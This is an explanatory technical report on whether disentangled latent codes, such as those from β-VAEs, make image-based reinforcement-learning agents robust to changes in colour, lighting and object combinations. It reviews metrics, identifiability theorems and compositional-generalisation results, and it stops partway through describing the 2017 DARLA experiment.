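# Do disentangled representations make reinforcement-learning policies robust to changes in visual appearance?

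## How agents act from images, and what a disentangled code is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. When the observation is a camera image, the agent has to choose its actions based on thousands of pixel values, and what it has learned often stops working when the colours, lighting or background change. One proposed remedy is a disentangled representation, a short list of numbers that describes the image, with separate numbers tracking separate properties of the scene. Repainting a wall would then change only the number for wall colour.

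### From pixels to actions

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, built a system that shows all the parts. A simulated robot finger with three joints has to reach a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The camera image goes into an encoder, a neural network that turns it into ten numbers. Those ten numbers are the latent code, and each of them is a latent unit. A second, smaller network, the policy, takes the code together with the joint angles and velocities and produces a command for the joints. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

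$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Träuble and colleagues trained the encoder first, on a fixed set of images, and froze it while the policy learned. In the more usual end-to-end arrangement a single network does both jobs and the reward shapes all of it.

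Nothing in that formula rewards a policy for ignoring colour. If every training image has a black background, a policy that depends on the blackness earns exactly as much reward as one that ignores it. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can hurt performance in a two-dimensional platform game. The agent sees a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and presses any combination of left, right and jump. It earns reward for each new stretch of ground and is penalised for jumping, for standing still and for time taken. The researchers trained agents against a black background with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) and tested them against a purple one, with the same physics and reward. The success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.07.

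If anything, that figure is too high, because it averages the best score that each of ten training runs reached at any point. On purple, the trained policy finished the course less often than a player that ignores the screen and holds down right and jump. That player succeeds 59% of the time, though with a much worse total reward. More varied training helped a good deal. The scores of agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds fell only from 0.80 to 0.65 on purple, lime and indigo.

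Cherepanov and colleagues also proved where such a loss has to come from. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, $o$ the image and $\xi$ the visual settings. The game draws an image from the distribution $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ and the policy picks an action from $\pi(a \mid o)$, so the agent's behaviour in state $s$ is

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s).$$

A new background does not change the game, only $\pi_\xi$. For example, the agent may stand on the same ledge, before the same gap, but press a different button. For any policy that acts on the current image alone, such changes in action account for the whole drop in performance.

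The same thing happens in scenes richer than those of platform games. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find a named object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. New surfaces on the walls, floors and ceilings cut the success of an end-to-end PPO agent from 0.94 to 0.59. How much an image's pixels change is a poor guide to how badly a policy will fail. Replacing only the goal object with a different-looking one of the same type cut success to 0.58, although it shifted the colours of the image by only about one grey level on a scale of 255. New lighting shifted them by about five and did no harm.

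### Generative factors, and codes that separate them

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) provides the usual illustration of the generative factors that a disentangled code should separate. Each image shows one object in a room and consists of 12,288 numbers, but the values of six factors determine it completely: floor colour, wall colour and object colour (ten values each), scale (eight), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen). The dataset contains every combination exactly once, which makes 480,000 images.

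A code is disentangled, or factorised, if each unit or small group of units responds to one factor and stays the same when the others change. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) adopted this definition when it brought such codes into reinforcement learning. If the wall colour changes in 3D Shapes, for example, one unit changes. In an entangled code, the units respond to mixtures of factors, so the same colour change can alter the entire code and leave the policy with inputs it has never received before, as the introductory blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

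The smallest example has two factors, wall colour $w$ and object colour $h$, each a number between 0 and 1. The code $(w, h)$ is disentangled. The code $(w+h,\ w-h)$ is entangled, because changing the wall colour changes both units. Entanglement concerns how a code arranges its information, not how much it contains. Here, both codes contain the same information, since half the sum of the entangled code's units is $w$ and half their difference is $h$.

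Researchers disagree about whether a disentangled code can use several units for one factor. Higgins and colleagues allow a group of units to represent one factor together. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, mostly require one unit per factor, partly because the right group is hard to find among the exponentially many possible ones.

### The β-VAE

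Real images come without a list of their factors, so the encoder has to find them unaided. Most attempts start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each image $x$ its encoder gives every unit a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the unit's value is then $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ random noise. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from these noisy values. The β-VAE adds one adjustable weight. In the notation of Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, training maximises

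$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of codes for image $x$, and $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given a code. Under the reference distribution $p(z)$, the components of the code are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term, called the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, measures how far $q(z \mid x)$ is from $p(z)$. When $\beta = 1$, the formula is the same as for the ordinary VAE.

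For a single unit the KL term equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and a unit with those values for every image is pure noise. For a unit that carries information about the image, say with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the term is about 2.3 nats (a nat is roughly 1.4 bits of information). The loss multiplies this term by $\beta$, so a higher $\beta$ means the same information must improve the reconstruction more to be kept. At $\beta = 4$ the penalty is about 9.2 nats, and the unit lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that.

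Why should a price on information pull the factors apart? Part of the answer is in Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, who split the KL term, averaged over the data, into three pieces:

$$I(z; x) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The first piece is the information the code holds about the image. The second, the total correlation, measures how much the units depend on one another, and the third keeps each unit close to its reference curve. Raising β increases the penalty on all three. The units of the mixed code $(w+h,\ w-h)$ are dependent, because if $w + h$ is at its maximum of 2, then $w - h$ must be 0. Chen and colleagues' variant, β-TCVAE, puts the extra weight on the total correlation alone, and it produced better-separated codes for a given quality of image model.

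Independence alone cannot explain disentanglement, though, because two factors with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread stay independent however they are rotated. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced another pressure toward disentanglement to the encoder's noise. For computational convenience, the encoder adds noise to each unit separately, which pushes the decoder to let different units change the image in unrelated (orthogonal) directions.

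The effect can be calculated for a linear decoder. Let $a_i$ be the squared strength of unit $i$'s effect on the image, relative to the pixel noise. With the best choice of $\sigma_i$, the units contribute $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \ln(1 + a_i/\beta)$ to the training loss. If one factor has $a = 100$, another has $a = 4$, and each has its own unit, this contribution is 3.1 at $\beta = 1$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives both units $a = 52$ and raises the contribution to 4.0. At $\beta = 4$, the same rotation raises it from 7.9 to 10.6, about three times the increase. If the two factors had equal $a$, rotation would not change the loss, so training would not favour separating them. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, extends the analysis to curved decoders and finds that separate noise favours disentanglement on average but does not guarantee it.

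Separation is not guaranteed in practice either. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) trained 1,080 β-VAEs, with β at 1, 2 or 4, on images of the robot finger and its cube. The only models that fully separated the factors were among those also given a hint in the form of pairs of images that differed in a single factor.

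Penalizing information heavily also makes the code hold less of it. Burgess and colleagues showed the order in which information is lost, using simple white shapes on a black background. They slowly raised the limit on a model's total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the code held only the shape's position. Scale began to enter at about 6, the reconstructions showed the right kind of shape at 15.4, and rotation came last, at 23.8. A shape drawn a few pixels out of place adds a large pixel-by-pixel error, whereas a slightly wrong angle adds little. In some of Higgins and colleagues' tasks, a larger β could likewise drop crucial things that took up few pixels. This is a problem for a policy because the β-VAE favors factors that change many pixels, and the goal object in Srivastava and colleagues' houses changed very few.

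### Scoring a code

When the true factors are known, as they are in simulated images, researchers can measure disentanglement. Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. For each factor, they calculate how much information each unit carries about it, as a fraction of the total information in that factor. The gap is the difference between the two highest values, and the MIG is the average gap over all factors. A score near 1 means that every factor has its own unit. The mixed code $(w+h,\ w-h)$ scores 0 because its two units carry the same amount of information about the wall.

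DCI, the other common score, has three parts, which *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) describes. Computing them involves training a small predictor, often a set of decision trees, to recover each factor from the code, then checking which units the predictor used. Disentanglement is high if each unit helps predict only one factor, and completeness is high if predicting each factor takes only one unit. Informativeness is how accurately the predictor recovers the factors, which Almudévar and Ortega note is desirable in any representation, disentangled or not. For example, the mixed code is perfectly informative in principle, whatever its MIG.

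In practice, it is hard to distinguish the effect of how well a code separates the factors from the effect of how much information it keeps. Among Dittadi and colleagues' models, both DCI and MIG rose strongly with the accuracy of tree-based predictors. Part of this correlation may come from the predictors, since a decision tree splits on one unit at a time and can use a separated code more easily than a rotated one with the same content. Either way, if a policy that uses a high-scoring encoder is robust, the reason may be the separation, or the encoder may have kept more of the information the policy needed.

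The scores also have faults. Mahon and colleagues showed that the usual ones allow a single unit to represent two factors, and found a unit that encoded both size and colour in a β-TCVAE trained on 3D Shapes. Scores that check units one at a time also miss a factor that can be recovered only from two units together. Most scores also assume that the factors vary independently, so a perfect encoder can score lower when the factors are correlated. In Almudévar and Ortega's example of fruit, a unit that encodes the shape of a banana inevitably carries information about the colour yellow.

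### Kinds of visual change

"Robust to a change in appearance" can mean several things, depending on what was new and to which part of the system. Sometimes familiar values appear together for the first time, and sometimes a value is itself new. Separately from that, the encoder may have met in its own training what the policy never saw. Dittadi and colleagues illustrate this second distinction with a coloured object. If the encoder has trained on red and blue objects and the network on top of it only on red, then blue is new to that network alone, while green is new to both. They call the two cases OOD1 and OOD2, for "out of distribution". With a cube in the robot's arena, the possibilities are these:

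| Kind of change | Encoder trained on | Policy trained on | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination, new to the policy only | Red and blue cubes on both sides | Red cubes on the left, blue on the right | Red cube on the right |
| New combination, new to the encoder too | Red cubes on the left, blue on the right | Red cubes on the left, blue on the right | Red cube on the right |
| New value, new to the policy only | Red and blue cubes | Red cubes | Blue cube |
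| New value, new to the encoder too | Red and blue cubes | Red cubes | Green cube |

Träuble and colleagues tested the cases in the last two rows on a larger scale. They trained encoders on eight cube colours and policies on four of those eight. They then tested the policies, first on the other four colours and then on colours that neither the encoders nor the policies had seen.

The rows marked "policy only" apply only when the encoder is trained separately on a wider range of images, as in DARLA, the agent Higgins and colleagues built. An end-to-end agent trains its encoder and policy on the same images, so anything new to the policy is also new to the encoder. The purple background and the repainted houses therefore both belong in the bottom row. Image augmentation, which means training on artificially altered copies of the images, can move a colour out of that row by adding it to the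 training images. Without something similar, training doesn't determine how the encoder responds to a green cube, either in the units that track the cube's position or in the one that tracks its colour.

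## The argument for transfer and the assumptions it needs

Higgins and colleagues argued for disentangled codes with the example of an agent that has to pick up oranges and avoid apples. During training, oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones. The test swaps the rooms, so the agent has seen each fruit and each room colour before, but not in these combinations.

End-to-end training does not require an agent to represent the fruit and the room separately. Higgins and colleagues expect the agent to learn one pattern for "orange in a blue room", which it treats as good, and another for "apple in a red room", which it treats as bad, because this is arguably the most efficient code for the training task. An orange in a red room matches neither pattern, so training does not determine how the policy will respond to it.

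Their alternative treats every image as the output of a simulator, $o = \mathrm{Sim}(\hat{s})$, where $\hat{s}$ is the list of factor values. The two environments share the simulator, the actions and, roughly, the physics and rewards, and differ only in which lists of values occur. An encoder that recovers the list from the image therefore works equally well in both, and a policy that depends only on the fruit entry treats an orange the same way in any room. The method is to train the encoder first, freeze it, train the policy in one environment, and expect zero-shot transfer to any other environment with the same factors.

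For that to work, four things have to be true:

1. **The encoder finds the factors.** If its own training images also showed oranges only in blue rooms, one unit could describe fruit and room together, and the images would give no reason to use two. Higgins and colleagues therefore require a separate pre-training environment with enough variety in the factors and in their combinations. That variety is extra training data, which an end-to-end agent doesn't get.
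2. **The encoder still reads the factors correctly after the change.** This is plausible for an orange in a red room if the encoder has seen such scenes. For a green room, when it has only ever seen blue and red ones, the argument gives no reason to expect it.
3. **The code keeps everything the task needs.** A β-VAE can drop an object that covers few pixels, and a small orange is such an object.
4. **The policy learns to ignore the irrelevant units.** The codes for an orange in a blue room and an orange in a red room aren't identical, since the room unit differs. Higgins and colleagues observe that a policy can learn to disregard that unit. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, repeat the point in a recent defence of disentanglement. But "can" is weaker than "will". In the training environment, room colour predicts reward exactly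 as well as fruit does.

### A worked example

The following calculation is original to this report. Instead of using reinforcement learning, it fits a linear policy to the right answers, so that every weight is easy to check by hand.

We can write each scene as a pair (object, room), where object is +1 for an orange and −1 for an apple, and room is +1 for a blue room and −1 for a red one. The policy computes the score $w_1 \cdot \text{object} + w_2 \cdot \text{room}$, then picks the fruit up if the score is positive and leaves it if the score is negative. The correct score is +1 for any orange and −1 for any apple.

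An orange in a blue room is encoded as $(1, 1)$ and an apple in a red room as $(-1, -1)$. Both scenes give the same equation, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which infinitely many policies satisfy. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the least-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is $(0.5, 0.5)$. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) also uses the least-norm solution as its model of learning. With these weights, an orange in a red room, $(1, -1)$, scores $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which favors neither action even though the code is perfectly disentangled.

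Adding one more training scene, apple-in-blue at $(-1, 1)$, fixes this by adding the equation $-w_1 + w_2 = -1$. Only $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$ satisfies both equations, so the orange in the red room, which is still absent from training, now scores +1.

If we next rotate the code by 45 degrees, its units become $(\text{object} - \text{room})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\text{object} + \text{room})/\sqrt{2}$, each of which mixes the two factors equally. The weights become $(0, 0.71)$ after two training scenes and $(0.71, 0.71)$ after three, but the scores for the orange in the red room are still 0 and +1. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot change the predictions of a least-norm fit.

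The result is different for a code with four units, one for each fruit-room pair, where the unit for the current pair is 1 and the others are 0. This code is fully informative, because a linear predictor trained on all four scenes identifies both fruit and room without error. But the unit for orange-in-red is 0 in every training scene, so its weight stays at 0, and the score for that scene is also 0.

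| Code | Score for orange-in-red after two training scenes | Score after adding apple-in-blue |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per factor | 0 | +1 |
| The same code rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | +1 |
| One unit per object-room pair | 0 | 0 |
| Factor units and pair units together | 0 | +0.67 |

So transfer in this example depends on whether swapping an apple for an orange shifts the code by the same amount and in the same direction in either room, not on whether each factor has its own unit. A code with this property is additive, meaning that it is the sum of one contribution from the fruit and one from the room. The pair code isn't additive, because which units change with the fruit depends on the room.

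The last row of the table is an in-between case. When both kinds of unit are available, the least-norm fit spreads its weight over them, and the weight on the pair units does not help in a new scene. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, in which a model learns the right rule but also partly memorises its training examples. They also describe a shortcut bias, in which a model exploits a correlation that happens to hold in the training data. The weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ are a simple example of shortcut bias. They conclude that disentangled codes are not sufficient for coping with new combinations, even in tasks where the model could learn the right rule.

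Real policies start from random weights, which can leave a subtler fault. Suppose that training on the original two scenes starts from $(0.4, -0.4)$. Those scenes change both weights by the same amount, so training ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$. The policy now looks robust, since the orange in the red room scores 0.8. But if some extreme colour sets the room unit to −12, the score is $0.9 - 1.2 = -0.3$, and the agent leaves the orange where it is. Further training on the two scenes would not remove the weight of 0.1 on the room unit, because the policy already fits both scenes exactly.

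A factor that never varies in the policy's training causes similar trouble. Suppose a robot needs a constant push of 0.5 and trains only in blue rooms, where the room unit is always +1. The policy can get the push from its constant term or from the room unit, and the least-norm fit takes 0.25 from each. In a red room the unit is -1, so the push falls to $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ and the robot stops pushing. This happens even though the encoder reads the room correctly, since the shift is new only to the policy.

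### When one unit per factor should matter

Whether rotating a code does harm depends on how the policy learns. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, called a learning method rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to all its training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty (on the sum of squared weights) has this property, and so do neural networks trained by backpropagation if their random starting weights favour no direction. With such a method, it makes no difference whether the factors line up with single units. Real policies are only approximately invariant, though, because Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, sets a separate step size for each weight.

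An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, makes a method no longer rotationally invariant. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which favours solutions that use few inputs. Decision trees that split on one input at a time aren't rotationally invariant either. Ng proved that with L1, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotationally invariant method, there is a problem with just one relevant input where the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. Ng also compared the two penalties on 100 training examples with one relevant input. As the total number of inputs rose to as many as 1,000, the error stayed very low with L1 but quickly approached 0.5, the level of guessing, with L2.

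A larger version of the fruit example, again this reference's own calculation, shows how the code and the penalty interact. Each scene now has four factors (fruit, room, lighting and floor), each set to +1 or −1. The policy trains on three scenes with an orange. In each, a different irrelevant factor (room, lighting or floor) is −1 and the other two are +1. The policy is then tested on an orange scene with all three irrelevant factors at −1.

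With one unit per factor, the fit with the smallest squared weights is $(0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, and the test orange scores $0.75 - 0.75 = 0$. The fit with the smallest absolute weights is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the orange scores +1. Suppose the code is then rotated so that one unit is half the sum of fruit, room, lighting and floor, and each of the other units is half the same sum with two of the signs reversed. The squared-weight fit still gives 0. The absolute-weight fit again uses a single unit, but it is now the one that adds all four factors, so the orange scores −1. A preference for few inputs therefore gives the correct score on the aligned code, but on the rotated code it gives a score of the same size with the wrong sign.

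In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a general argument for disentanglement. Let $W$ hold the correct weights on the true factors, and let the matrix $L$ turn the factors into the code. The correct weights on the code are then $WL^{-1}$. Without a penalty, the fitted model makes the same predictions for any invertible $L$. But suppose the task depends on only a few factors, so that most columns of $W$ are zero. If $L$ merely reorders and rescales the factors, $WL^{-1}$ has just as many zero columns. If $L$ mixes them, the zero columns may disappear, and a limit on the number of inputs can then exclude the correct weights.

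In their simulation, a disentangled code with an L1 penalty gave the best predictions when 5% of the factors mattered and there were very few training examples. With more examples, every pairing of code and penalty did about equally well. An agent that collects millions of frames from only a handful of visual settings still has very few examples from which to learn which colours to ignore. Träuble and colleagues had already tried an L1 penalty on real policies for their robot finger.

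Alignment could also help when the encoder encodes a new colour incorrectly. In the two-factor example, the three-scene policy on the aligned code has weights $(1, 0)$, so an error in the room unit doesn't change the score. On the rotated code, the same policy works because the room's effects on the two units cancel, which requires both units to be accurate. Suppose a new colour corresponds to a room value of −3, and neither unit can leave its training range of ±1.41. For an orange, the first unit should be 2.83 but stops at 1.41, while the second is correctly −1.41, so the score falls from +1 to 0. The aligned code keeps its advantage only if the encoder's errors are confined to the room unit, and an encoder not trained on the colour might encode the fruit incorrectly as well.

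Batra and Sukhatme make a stronger claim about an agent's value function, which estimates the future reward from each action. Their theorem states that if irrelevant factors have no effect on this function, then no unit can mix a relevant factor with an irrelevant one. They reason that a change in the irrelevant factor would otherwise alter the estimate. The rotated code is a counterexample to the theorem as they state it. Both of its units mix fruit and room, but with weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ the room's two effects cancel and the score depends only on the fruit.

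### Finding the factors from images alone

So far we have assumed that the encoder can identify the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can be guaranteed to discover them from images alone.

For example, wall colour and object colour might be independent factors that follow bell curves of equal spread. Plotted against each other, their values form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation. The images can therefore be explained in two ways: the factors could be the two colours, or they could be two mixtures of the colours, which the simulator unmixes before it draws the scene. Both explanations give every image the same probability, so more images of the same kind cannot be used to tell which is right. Yet a code that is disentangled under one explanation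 is entangled under the other.

The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For these there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new coordinate depends on every original factor. This also applies to factors whose joint distribution isn't rotationally symmetric. For example, if two colours are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such function maps each colour to a normal distribution, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and maps the result back to the range from 0 to 1. It turns the colours (0.50, 0.84) into (0.24, 0.76). Changing only the first colour, to 0.84, changes both new coordinates, giving (0.50, 0.92).

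Curved mixing like this is a worse problem for a policy than a plain rotation, because the resulting code isn't additive. A linear policy trained on three corners of the colour square could give the wrong score at the fourth.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but some attempts may still succeed. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real images may have structure that leads some models to the true factors rather than to a mixture of them. The separate noise on each unit of a β-VAE gives it a built-in preference for the true factors, but not a reliable one. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.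 They found no dependable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors.

Extra signals can settle what images alone leave open:

- **Paired images.** Two images that differ only in wall colour change one unit of an aligned code and both units of a rotated one. Training that favours few changes within a pair will therefore favour the aligned code. Dittadi and colleagues' hint to their encoders was of this kind.
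- **Time.** An object's position changes from frame to frame, while the wall colour usually stays the same for a whole episode. A unit that mixes the two does neither. TED, the method of Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the order of frames in this way. Time is less help with two factors that change in the same manner.
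- **Actions.** Pushing a cube changes its position and leaves the wall colour alone. Locatello and colleagues name interaction as a promising direction.
- **Many tasks.** If each of many tasks depends on only a few factors, the tasks themselves carry information about what the factors are. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a shared code that lets every task use as few units as possible must be disentangled.

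An agent's experience already includes the order of its frames and the actions it took, but DARLA's β-VAE used neither. It treated the frames as unrelated images, which is the case the theorem covers.

### What theory guarantees about new combinations

Even when a network is given the true factors, it can fail on new combinations of them if it has the wrong structure. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) gave networks the exact position, shape, size and colour of two simple figures and trained them to draw the scene. The training scenes varied one figure while the other stayed at or near a standard appearance. An ordinary network drew new scenes of that kind well, with an $R^2$ of 0.948, where 1 is perfect. Over all combinations its $R^2$ was −0.500, which is worse than drawing the average image every time. A network of matching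 size that drew each figure separately and then laid one over the other scored 0.957 on new scenes of the training kind and 0.951 over all combinations.

They also proved when such success is certain. The true scene must have the form

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \ldots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where each $\varphi_k$ draws one component and $C$ combines the drawings, and the learned model must use the same $C$. Every value of every component has to occur somewhere in training. The training scenes must also vary enough to reveal each component fully, so a figure that is always half hidden behind the other doesn't qualify. Given these conditions and some technical ones, a model that fits the training combinations perfectly also fits all the others.

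As expected, breaking the conditions lowered the overall $R^2$. It fell to 0.895 when a range of positions was left out, with the errors concentrated in the gap, and to 0.589 when the figures were kept so close together that parts of one were never visible. The theorem concerns networks that turn known factors into images, so it doesn't apply directly to an encoder or a policy. The ordinary network's failure is still a reason for caution, because a standard policy network that takes a perfect code as input is also an ordinary network.

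*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studies a linear classifier on top of a fixed encoder, which is closer to a policy. Suppose there are two factors with $n$ values each, the code is additive, and the contributions of the different values are as independent as possible. Then two training combinations per value are enough for the classifier to get every other combination right. With ten fruits and ten room colours, that means 20 scenes out of 100. With two values per factor, as in the worked example, the result is trivial, because two combinations per value already include all four.

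Their experiments also suggest that additive codes come from varied training data. They trained image classifiers from scratch on different shares of the possible combinations. With about a quarter of the combinations, both factors were fully readable from the network's internal code, but the code became strongly additive only above about three quarters. Showing the networks four times as many images of the same few combinations barely helped, and accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points lower. Varied data produced the additive code without any disentanglement penalty, so when a robust agent has an additive code, the data may explain both.

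Is an additive code also necessary? Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that it is, under a demanding definition of success. They consider factors with two values each and a linear classifier that gradient descent trains with the standard logistic loss. The classifier has to get every combination right after training on any permitted set of scenes, and its predicted probabilities mustn't depend on which permitted set it was. One kind of permitted set consists of a starting scene plus, for each factor, one scene that differs from it in that factor alone. The three training scenes of the worked example are such a set, with apple-in-blue as the starting scene. Success then requires a code of the form

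$$z_c = \sum_i u_{i, c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) \ \text{ for } i \neq j.$$

Here $c$ lists the factor values and $u_{i,c_i}$ is the contribution of factor $i$. Success requires the code to be additive, with each factor moving it at right angles to the movement caused by every other factor. These conditions are also sufficient. Neither condition depends on what single units encode, so the rotated fruit code satisfies both, as does the aligned one.

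In large pretrained image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, additive contributions accounted for 40 to 60% of the relevant variation in the code. Models with more additive codes did better on new combinations. This correlation fits the theorem, but the models also differ in many other ways.

Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out the limits of additivity. They studied kernel models, which approximate some neural networks and are easier to analyse, on codes in which the similarity of two scenes depends only on how many factor values they share. With two factors, the output for any new combination is always a sum $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$. This works if the right action depends on the fruit alone, but not if the agent should pick up only oranges in blue rooms and apples in red ones. A linear policy with a constant term can fit orange-in-blue (+1), apple-in-red (+1) and apple-in-blue (−1)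 exactly, but it then gives orange-in-red a score of $1 + 1 - (-1) = 3$, where the right answer is −1. With three or more factors, these models can use pairs of values they have seen together, so they can solve some tasks of this sort. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, offer a theory that allows for more complex interactions by breaking high-level concepts down into simpler ones that recur in similar contexts.

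None of these guarantees extends to new values. Wiedemer and colleagues treat an unseen value as a problem of interpolation or extrapolation, which their theorem doesn't cover, and the other results also assume that training included every value. The guarantees apply to an orange in a red room if both are familiar, but not to the purple background in Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game, which the agent saw after training only on black.

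## The 2017 DARLA experiment

Higgins and colleagues published the argument in 2017 along with DARLA (DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent), an agent that puts it into practice. Years later, Batra and Sukhatme knew of no other algorithm, apart from their own, that learns a disentangled representation of images for zero-shot transfer. The experiment compared DARLA with ordinary agents and with agents whose encoders had the same architecture and training images as DARLA's but learned entangled representations. The, second comparison makes the experiment the first controlled test of the idea.

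### Learning to see, then learning to act

In the first stage of training, which Higgins and colleagues call "learning to see", a simple agent moves around collecting images without reward, and a β-VAE learns to encode them. In the second stage, "learning to act", they freeze the encoder and use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a policy on its codes. Finally, they put the agent in a changed environment and measure its reward with no further training.

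Training the encoder in a separate stage keeps the reward from influencing it and also avoids a problem with the training data. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the β-VAE assumes its training images are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The images an agent sees while it learns to act don't fit this assumption, because they follow one another in time and change as the agent improves.

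The researchers also controlled what the encoder saw. In a video game with rooms and objects, they showed it every type of object in every type of room, so that neither predicted the other. They gave the agent that collected the data a policy of avoiding walls, because otherwise close-ups of walls dominated the images. They made a robot arm reach for phantom objects at random positions, so that its posture did not indicate where the visible object was. Arranging the data this way requires knowing the factors in advance, although the encoder never receives labels.

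The encoder has 32 latent units. For the game, the researchers chose β by eye. They grouped the trained models by how many units carried information, then varied one unit at a time and checked whether only one thing changed in the decoded picture. *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (2021) reran DARLA on a car-racing game and found that β strongly affects how well the method transfers.

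### Keeping small objects in the code

The ordinary β-VAE failed in the game because, at values of β high enough to separate the factors, its reconstructions showed the room without the objects. An 8×8-pixel can covers less than 1% of an 84×84-pixel image, so leaving it out adds little to a pixel-by-pixel loss.

Higgins and colleagues therefore changed what the β-VAE has to reconstruct. They first trained another network, a denoising autoencoder, to repair damaged images. They blacked out a random rectangle in each image, and the network had to produce the original, passing everything through a bottleneck of 100 numbers on the way. Then they froze this network and used the activity $J(x)$ of one of its layers as a description of image $x$. The β-VAE still draws a picture $\hat{x}$, but training now maximises

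$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\,\big\|J(\hat{x}) - J(x)\big\|_2^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

An object can affect a denoising autoencoder's features much more than it affects the total pixel error, so leaving it out of the code is penalized more when the loss is computed on those features. Higgins and colleagues say they used a denoising autoencoder because it worked best, and with it the code retained the objects.

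The change also alters the meaning of β. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE only when the reconstruction loss uses pixel probabilities. When it uses distances between features, β only sets the balance between the two terms. DARLA's β of 1 in the game therefore cannot be compared with its β of 175 on the robot arm, where the researchers kept the ordinary pixel loss.

### The three transfer tests

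The game runs in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional, first-person environment. The agent starts at a random place in a room that holds equal numbers of two types of object and has 60 seconds to pick them up. One type (cans or balloons) gives +1 and the other (hats or cakes) gives −1, so an agent that cannot tell them apart scores about 0. During training, cakes and balloons appeared in both green and pink rooms, but hats and cans appeared only in green ones. The test put hats and cans in a pink room.

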